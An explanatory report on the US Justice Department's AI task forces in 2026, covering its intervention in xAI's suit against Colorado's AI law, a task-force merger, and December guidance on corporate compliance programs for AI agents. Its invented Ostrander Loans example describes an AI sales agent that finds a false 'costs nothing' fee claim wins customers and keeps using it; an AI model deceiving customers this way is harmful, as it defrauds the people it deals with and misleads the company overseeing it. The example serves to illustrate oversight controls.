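The department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which limits states' power to treat people differently because of race or sex. It objected that Colorado's law makes companies prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes. To do that, it argued, a company must "expressly use demographic characteristics" when it builds a model, as quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. In the department's view, the law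 therefore forces companies to discriminate.

A hiring program that deducts points for gaps in employment would rank women lower on average, because more of them have taken time off to raise children. If the employer responded by adding points to every woman's score, the department's objection would be strong. But the employer could instead drop the question about gaps, which would treat every applicant the same way. It would need to know applicants' sex to discover the problem, but not to score them. The Supreme Court also accepted liability for unintentional discrimination in housing in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), while warning against remedies that amount to quotas. The department's argument therefore seems too broad, though it might succeed against particular ways of complying with the law.

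The department also challenged an exemption in the law for AI systems that companies use "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to Barnes & Thornburg's summary, the department argues that Colorado authorizes intentional discrimination without the justification the Constitution requires. Colorado could answer that the exemption doesn't require companies to do anything, and that federal civil rights law still applies to companies that use it. Even if the department won on this point, a judge might strike down only the exemption.

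Choosing equal protection had a procedural advantage. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join a private equal protection suit over race or sex if he certifies that it is of general public importance. Joining a suit this way avoids the problem from the Philadelphia case.

Cole reports in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the department into the case within hours. He also approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser and suspended the deadlines. According to Jenner & Block, Weiser had agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for a preliminary injunction. The company would file that request only after Weiser finished writing rules under the law.

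The pause helped xAI, but Weiser accepted it voluntarily, and no court is known to have ruled on the department's arguments. Colorado's legislature was also considering a compromise bill, SB 26-189, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). A federal suit can help push a state to rewrite its law even if the suit's legal theory is doubtful, because the state has to pay for years of litigation and companies don't know which rules will apply.

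### How much of this was the AI Litigation Task Force's work?

It is unclear whether the AI Litigation Task Force was responsible for the Colorado case. The department didn't mention it in its press statement, though Jenner & Block thinks the intervention may well have resulted from Trump's order. Harmeet Dhillon spoke for the department, and Axios quoted her attacking laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". She heads the Civil Rights Division, which wasn't among the members Bondi named and might have brought the same case without the task force.

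The Commerce Department was due to publish a list of onerous state laws on 11 March, but it had not done so when the Justice Department went to court in Denver six weeks later. The Justice Department didn't need a referral to identify Colorado's law, because Trump had already named it in his order. The missing list made it harder to predict which other states the Justice Department would challenge next.

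The AI Litigation Task Force has no other confirmed suit, intervention or warning letter to a state from before October. That is a thin public record for a group with a single job and nine months to do it. Some of its work may have been less visible, such as studying state laws or advising the White House on which ones to challenge. The task force didn't obviously deter states. On 18 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harm from AI, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

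### The terms of the merger

Geekweek Interia, which has the best available account of the merger, reports that the Super Intelligence Task Force takes over the AI Litigation Task Force's duties, employees, records and ongoing work. The exact wording of the October memorandum's merger clause is unconfirmed.

It is also unconfirmed whether Blanche formally rescinded Bondi's memorandum, though he could have done so in one sentence. If the duties and staff have moved, her memorandum has little effect even if it is still in force.

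The president's order is harder to deal with because Blanche can't rescind it. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging state AI laws, but the merged task force also coordinates hacking and fraud cases. Blanche could keep the lawyers on the state cases in a separate group within the task force, or Trump may have approved the change. A state couldn't use the mismatch to get a lawsuit dismissed, because the order, like most executive orders, includes a clause denying anyone the right to enforce it in court.

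For the same reason, the instruction to consult White House advisers about state laws probably still applies. Trump's order also includes it, so it would remain in effect even if Bondi's memorandum didn't.

It is unconfirmed who now directs the state-law cases, but Woodward is the most likely choice. He is the Associate Attorney General, a post whose holder served as vice chair of the earlier task force, and the divisions that would handle such suits normally report to him. The Solicitor General would still have to approve appeals. The merger need not formally change the Denver case, because the party to the suit is the United States, not a task force.

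Challenging state laws seems to be a task inherited from the AI Litigation Task Force, not one of the six functions. Geekweek Interia mentions the takeover separately from the functions, and none of them describes such suits well. The closest is civil enforcement against the misuse of AI, but a state that regulates AI isn't misusing it. Another function, advising on future rules, doesn't cover suing over existing ones. The department's public statements in November, as J News Network reproduces them, concern misuse and innovation but not state laws.

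The distinction could affect how long the lawsuits last. A later Attorney General who wanted to end the dispute with the states could stop suing them and leave the rest of the task force unchanged. For now, the chairs have to divide their staff between the lawsuits and the task force's other work, and it is unconfirmed whether the October memorandum gives either one priority.

### Fighting misuse and fighting state rules

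Critics can fairly ask why the body that prosecutes the misuse of AI should also challenge laws meant to prevent it. CBS News cites Brookings Institution findings that most AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 aimed to protect people, for example by restricting deepfakes or making companies disclose that a customer is talking to a chatbot. If the task force persuaded a court to strike down a state's deepfake law, scammers in that state might be less deterred from using deepfakes.

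The two jobs could conflict over SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. If Woodward's lawyers persuaded a court to strike down the law, developers would no longer be bound by one of the few legal duties that produce the regular risk reports Weiss has called for.

The task force might also have to coordinate a criminal case against a company that the department is supporting in another court. In Denver, for example, the department is arguing alongside xAI's lawyers. If investigators later suspected xAI of a crime, prosecutors and civil lawyers could keep the two cases apart, but people outside the department would have reason to wonder whether the alliance affected the investigation.

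The merger also complicates contact with the White House. The president's advisers are expected to help choose which state laws to challenge, which is defensible because suing a state over its regulations is largely a matter of policy. The department's rules restrict similar discussions with the White House about whom to prosecute. Some of the same people may now take part in both kinds of discussion and will have to remember which rules apply. The risk is real in New York's case, since Trump publicly urged Bondi in 2025 to act against James.

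Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the December order an "illegal power grab" and introduced a bill to block it, according to CBS News. That description goes too far if it includes the lawsuits, because the Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law and the court can refuse. Markey's objection is stronger against the idea that a president's policy can displace state law by itself.

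The administration sees no contradiction between promoting AI innovation and preventing misuse. Woodward said in November that the task force would "promote innovation and prevent the misuse of Super Intelligence", and in December Weiss talked about balancing "innovation and sound governance", according to the Department of Justice. In its statement on the Colorado case, the department argued that success in AI depends on "removing barriers to innovation and adoption across sectors", as quoted by Proskauer.

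These phrases rest on a reasonable argument. Prosecutors go after people who have done something wrong, while regulations impose costs on every company, including the careful ones. A ten-person startup may not be able to afford lawyers to track the AI laws of 50 states. It could more easily follow one national standard, and tough prosecution would deter the few who set out to cause harm.

Airlines show that this combination can work. Congress stopped the states from regulating fares and routes but kept federal safety rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a plane before it crashes. Congress could create the system the reply describes for AI, but it hasn't. The White House Accord is voluntary, and prosecutors mostly act after the damage is done and need proof of intent. If a court blocked a state's AI law now, no national standard would replace it.

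How much the conflict matters depends on which state laws the task force challenges. The law in the Colorado case is about discrimination, so blocking it wouldn't remove a tool against hackers or scammers. It would be more serious if the task force sued over California's incident reporting or tried to stop states from using their general consumer laws in cases like California's suit against OpenAI. The task force isn't known to have tried either.

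The merger might even prevent some of these mistakes. The Criminal Division and the FBI had no seat on the AI Litigation Task Force as Bondi set it up. Before the department challenges a state law in court, Weiss can now tell Woodward that the law produces evidence prosecutors need. If they disagree, Blanche would have to choose between helping his prosecutors and following the president's order.

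## The first product: guidance on corporate compliance

On 3 December 2026 Blanche issued the task force's first public document, nine pages of guidance for prosecutors assessing the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance program is a company's internal system for preventing, detecting and reporting breaches of law. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance creates no new legal duties and that Blanche writes the department will not be a "general regulator" of AI. Companies still have reason to study the guidance, because it covers what prosecutors will look for after something has gone wrong.

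### How a compliance program affects a case

Because companies are liable for their employees' crimes, prosecutors could charge many more companies than they do. The Justice Manual, the department's guide for its staff, lists what prosecutors should weigh before charging a company, including how serious the crime was, how many people took part, whether the company has a record, how badly an indictment would hurt innocent employees, and the quality of its compliance program. They assess the program both as it was at the time of the crime and as it is when they decide on charges.

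Prosecutors' opinion of a company's compliance program influences how they resolve the case, the size of the penalty and the promises the company has to make, according to Shearman's *A Stark Warning From the DOJ to Consider AI Risks*. Prosecutors can drop the matter, suspend the charges under an agreement or insist on a guilty plea. They can also require the company to pay an outside monitor, usually for a few years, to check its conduct and report to the government.

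The federal sentencing guidelines recommend lower fines for companies with effective compliance programs. A convicted company starts with a "culpability score" of 5, which means its base fine is multiplied by between 1 and 2. An effective program lowers the score by 3 points, and at a score of 2 the multipliers run from 0.4 to 0.8. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, the recommended range drops from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. Very few convicted companies have ever received this reduction, probably in part because prosecutors tend not to charge companies with good programs.

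Since March 2026 one policy has covered all of the department's corporate criminal cases except antitrust. It replaced the separate policies of components and US attorneys' offices, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Unless there are aggravating circumstances, the department will decline to prosecute a company that discloses its own misconduct, cooperates and repairs the damage, according to Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*. For companies that don't qualify, later improvements to a company's compliance program can still reduce the penalty and the need for a monitor, Faegre Drinker (2026) notes. The policy gives companies a strong reason to detect misconduct early, because they have to know about it before they can disclose it.

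### What Blanche tells prosecutors

Blanche sets out six principles, which supplement the Justice Manual and the Criminal Division's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, a list of questions for prosecutors. Robinson gives the fullest account of the principles.

Blanche begins with liability: "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense." Unexpected behavior by an AI system is not a crime in itself, and giving a task to an AI doesn't excuse the people responsible for it. They can be guilty if they took part with the required mental state. For some offenses willful blindness is enough, which the Supreme Court described in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A clear case would be a manager who suspects that an AI sales agent is lying to customers and switches off its logs so that he won't find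 out. In a footnote, Blanche notes that prosecutors also have civil tools, such as the False Claims Act.

He then says that poor compliance controls do not by themselves prove a company's intent "under most statutes". One exception is the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to run a program against money laundering, so not having an adequate one can be an offense.

The separation also helps companies, because a crime doesn't prove that the program was bad. Prosecutors may give credit to a program that paid appropriate attention to AI even if it missed the misconduct. Detection that leads to prompt repairs and self-reporting "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively", according to the guidance as quoted by Smalley. Without such assurance, a company might prefer not to look for problems.

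Prosecutors then ask three questions about every compliance program: is it well designed, does it have enough resources and authority, and does it work in practice? For a company that uses AI agents, the question about authority may be the most revealing. A compliance officer has little authority if they have to ask the sales department before shutting down a profitable agent.

To assess delegation, prosecutors examine what the company let the AI do, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Neither technical permissions nor an instruction to "follow the law" is enough alone. The model may misinterpret an instruction or fail to follow it. Permissions are more reliable because other software blocks forbidden actions, but permitted actions can still cause harm, as when an agent that can only send email sends lies.

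The principle on records is the most specific. Prosecutors ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people decided, did and told others to do, what warnings they had, and what the AI system did. Blanche's sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

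Good records matter more for AI agents than for most older software, because running the same model again may not produce the same answer and the supplier may have since replaced the model. A useful log would record the model's version, its instructions, the data it looked up, each action it took and the name of anyone who approved an action. Blanche does not prescribe such a list or any particular way of keeping records.

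He names one practice for prosecutors to examine, "zero data retention", in which the company that supplies the model doesn't store the customer's prompts or the model's answers, with some exceptions. Prosecutors should ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A hospital might reasonably choose it to keep patients' details off a supplier's servers, and could still keep its own encrypted log. How prosecutors will respond when a privacy law required the company to delete the data is less clear, and Robinson lists this as an issue to watch.

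The content of the sixth principle is unconfirmed. Smalley reports other expectations without tying them to a principle. Prosecutors will consider how well a company's leaders seem to understand the risks of AI, and companies should be ready to explain how management hears about incidents and responds to them.

According to Robinson, Blanche also cites the White House Accord and calls it informative. Prosecutors still can't enforce the accord, but they may now compare a company's controls with the accord's four layers. That seems fair to OpenAI and Google, which signed it, but it would be harsh on a small firm that rents a model from one of them and has no board committee to oversee AI.

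### What has changed since 2024

The Criminal Division added its first questions about AI to the *Evaluation* on 23 September 2024. *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update* (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024) describes that version as the fifth. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the division consulted corporate compliance executives about it beforehand.

Prosecutors were to ask whether a company had assessed the risks of the technology it used and how much humans were involved, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024). Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* quotes Nicole Argentieri, who then headed the division, as saying that this applied to companies' use of AI "both in their business and in their compliance programs". Prosecutors were also to ask whether controls kept a system to its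 intended purpose, what standard of human decision-making the company compared it with, and how quickly staff could catch and correct its bad decisions.

Much of the December guidance covers oversight, monitoring and testing, which prosecutors were already asking about two years earlier. The new material mostly addresses AI agents. The 2024 questions suit a program that scores loan applications for an employee to approve. But an agent may write to the customer, change the terms and book the loan before any employee looks, so it matters much more what the agent had permission to do and whether anyone can reconstruct what it did.

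The attention to zero data retention is new for AI, but in 2023 the Criminal Division added similar questions about employees who did business on messaging apps that delete messages automatically. Blanche has extended that concern to suppliers of AI models.

The December guidance also has a wider reach than the *Evaluation*. The Attorney General issued it to the whole department, while the *Evaluation* comes from one division, though prosecutors elsewhere use it. The guidance expressly covers companies that develop AI as well as those that use it. Blanche's statements on liability have no counterpart in the 2024 questions, which covered the quality of a compliance program, not when a company is guilty.

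### Weiss's three practices

In the Justice Department's press release, Weiss urged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". Neglecting these practices doesn't in itself break the law, but they fit the guidance closely enough that a company would be wise to have evidence that it follows each one.

Scoping an agent's authority means deciding in advance what it may do and having other software enforce the decision. A shop might let an agent issue refunds of up to $200 and send larger ones to a person. The shop could show a prosecutor the dated settings, the name of the manager who approved them and a log of the times the software blocked the agent. The log is the best evidence of the three, because a written policy doesn't show that the shop enforced it.

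Monitoring an agent's impact means watching for signs such as complaints, refund requests and unexpected charges, which is different from monitoring activity such as the number of emails it sent today. Evidence of this monitoring would be the alerts, how long each took to reach a person, and what that person did.

If nobody acts on a monitoring alert, it can later help prove that the company knew about the problem. But a company that gave up monitoring for this reason could look willfully blind, and it would lose the chance to report a problem before the FBI finds it.

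Independent testers are people who didn't build the system and don't profit if it passes. They can come from outside the company or from a separate internal team. A company could show the testers' full report, a description of the access they had, and a dated list of repairs. A favorable report would be weak evidence if the testers saw only a demonstration. "Welcome" may also mean letting outside researchers look for faults without threatening to sue them.

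Companies often order such tests through their lawyers to keep the results privileged. The Justice Manual bars prosecutors from asking a company to waive that privilege, so the company must decide whether disclosing the results would help it.

### An invented example: a lender's false promise

Ostrander Loans, an invented online lender, has an AI agent that emails customers and offers to replace their old loans with new ones for a $400 fee. The agent finds that more people accept when it tells them that switching "costs nothing". A sales manager reads one of these emails, knows the claim is false, sees how well it works and adds thousands of customers to the mailing list.

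The manager has probably committed wire fraud, and because he did it for Ostrander, prosecutors could also charge the company. This is true whether or not Ostrander has good controls.

**With the controls**, the agent can quote fees only from the official price list, and software holds back any email with a wrong figure. An email saying "costs nothing" contains no figure, so it gets through. But after an outside tester warned about vague promises, Ostrander had built a program that compares emails with customers' bills. On the second day the program finds a mismatch and alerts the compliance officer, who shuts the agent down within an hour. By then 310 customers have paid $124,000 in fees. Ostrander refunds them, fires the manager and reports itself to the department two weeks later.

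**Without the controls**, the agent has an instruction to follow the law, but nothing else limits what it can write. Complaints go to an inbox that the sales manager runs. The model's supplier stores nothing, and Ostrander keeps no copies of its own. After five months, 9,000 customers have paid $3.6 million in fees, and the company learns of the problem when FBI agents arrive.

| What the prosecutor examines | With the controls | Without the controls |
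|---|---|---|
| What the agent could do | Its limits matched the risk but had a gap | It could write anything |
| How Ostrander found out | Through its own alert, on the second day | From the FBI, after five months |
| Who could stop the agent | The compliance officer, who did | In practice the sales manager, who wanted it to continue |
| What the records show | Every email, and the manager adding names | Little beyond the customers' own copies |
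| Likely result for Ostrander | No charges | Suspended charges or a guilty plea, a fine and perhaps a monitor |

In the version with controls, prosecutors would give little weight to the gap in the email filter, because Ostrander had tested the agent, acted on the warning and caught what the filter missed. They could rely on the March policy to decline to charge the company, and use its logs to charge the manager.

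In the other version, customers' emails still reveal the lie despite the missing records. But Ostrander can't show when the false promise began or that senior managers never saw it, which might have reduced its penalty. If Ostrander signs an agreement, the department's Corporate Enforcement Section would check that it meets the terms, since that section will oversee how companies carry out criminal settlements, Appel (2026) reports in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*. The planned whistleblower program might also have ended the scheme earlier by giving one of Ostrander's engineers a reason to report it.

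Poor records could, however, help a company escape prosecution. If the missing logs were the only proof that the manager had read the email, prosecutors might be unable to show that anyone at Ostrander intended to deceive. Without a guilty employee, they couldn't charge the company, however bad its compliance program was. Obstruction charges wouldn't fit either, because a company that never kept logs hasn't destroyed any.

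Ostrander would also avoid a fraud charge if the agent made up the promise and no employee noticed, but the Federal Trade Commission or a state could still sue over the deceptive statements.

### Whether the guidance amounts to regulation

As of 5 December, two days after the December guidance was released, no named lawyer is known to have assessed it. But lawyers and the trade press have argued about its predecessors for years, and the same objections apply.

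One concern is that guidance of this kind becomes regulation in practice. In *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, the Volkov Law Group wrote of the 2024 version that the department's compliance guidance has "talismanic significance". Appel's *DOJ updates ECCP to include AI risks whistleblower protections* reported that companies under prosecution "must show" robust compliance for their AI, although the guidance's questions were never binding. The headline of Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) also treats the December text as a standard.

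On her first day as Attorney General, Pam Bondi set out a test for improper guidance in the Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025). She wrote that guidance is unlawful if it purports to have a direct effect on private parties' rights and duties, or otherwise acts "as a substitute for rulemaking". Blanche's guidance complies, at least formally, because it is addressed to prosecutors and says it creates no new duty.

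Blanche himself has criticized this sort of pressure. In April 2025, as Deputy Attorney General, he told prosecutors to stop bringing cases that in effect regulated digital assets such as cryptocurrency. He accused the previous administration of a "reckless strategy of regulation by prosecution", as quoted in Mondaq's *Deputy Attorney General Memorandum Ending Regulation by Prosecution*.

Companies are under pressure because few of them can risk a trial. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was convicted of obstruction in 2002, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm had collapsed. Most companies settle, so judges rarely review whether prosecutors assessed a compliance program fairly. Government contractors have even more to lose, since a conviction can bar them from bidding on government contracts.

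Still, the December guidance differs from actual regulation. *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that in November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI and AI agents. Those examiners can inspect a bank that has done nothing wrong, which prosecutors can't do. For most companies, the guidance therefore works more like insurance than a rule. They can decide how much to invest in compliance, and many small firms will reasonably invest less than a bank would.

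The complaint that the guidance is too vague is stronger. Woodward says that it will "provide predictability", but much of it depends on whether a company's choices were reasonable. A hospital can learn from it that prosecutors may ask about zero data retention, but not whether its own arrangement is acceptable. One prosecutor might accept the hospital's concern for privacy, while another might think it should have kept a log. The overlapping mandates that Gibson Dunn's lawyers described in Law360 make such disagreements more likely.

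Prosecutors in the National Fraud Enforcement Division also have their own instructions. They "must place great weight" on factors such as whether a corporate fraud involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offenses, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that they should also follow department-wide policies on corporate cases. That should limit the differences, but Ostrander would probably get more attention if its loans had government backing, even with the same compliance program.

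Blanche chose flexibility over a fixed rule, and the task force may revise the guidance as the technology changes. A fixed rule, such as credit for any company that keeps its agents' logs for two years, would have offered more certainty. But many companies would have kept the logs and done nothing else, and the rule would have suited a lender's agent better than one that runs a chemical plant. With flexible guidance, a company can't be sure how a prosecutor in 2029 will regard a decision it made in 2026, and it can't later create logs it never kept.

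Other critics want the department to do more. Smalley notes that the guidance appeared while the administration faced a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers over its hands-off approach to AI. The guidance won't satisfy people who want the government to check AI systems before they cause harm.

Woodward's claim of predictability is half right, because companies know the questions but not which answers the department will accept. The department could supply some of those answers as cases come in. For years, the Criminal Division has published short letters explaining why it declined to prosecute particular companies. Companies would learn more from a few detailed letters about AI agents than from another set of principles.
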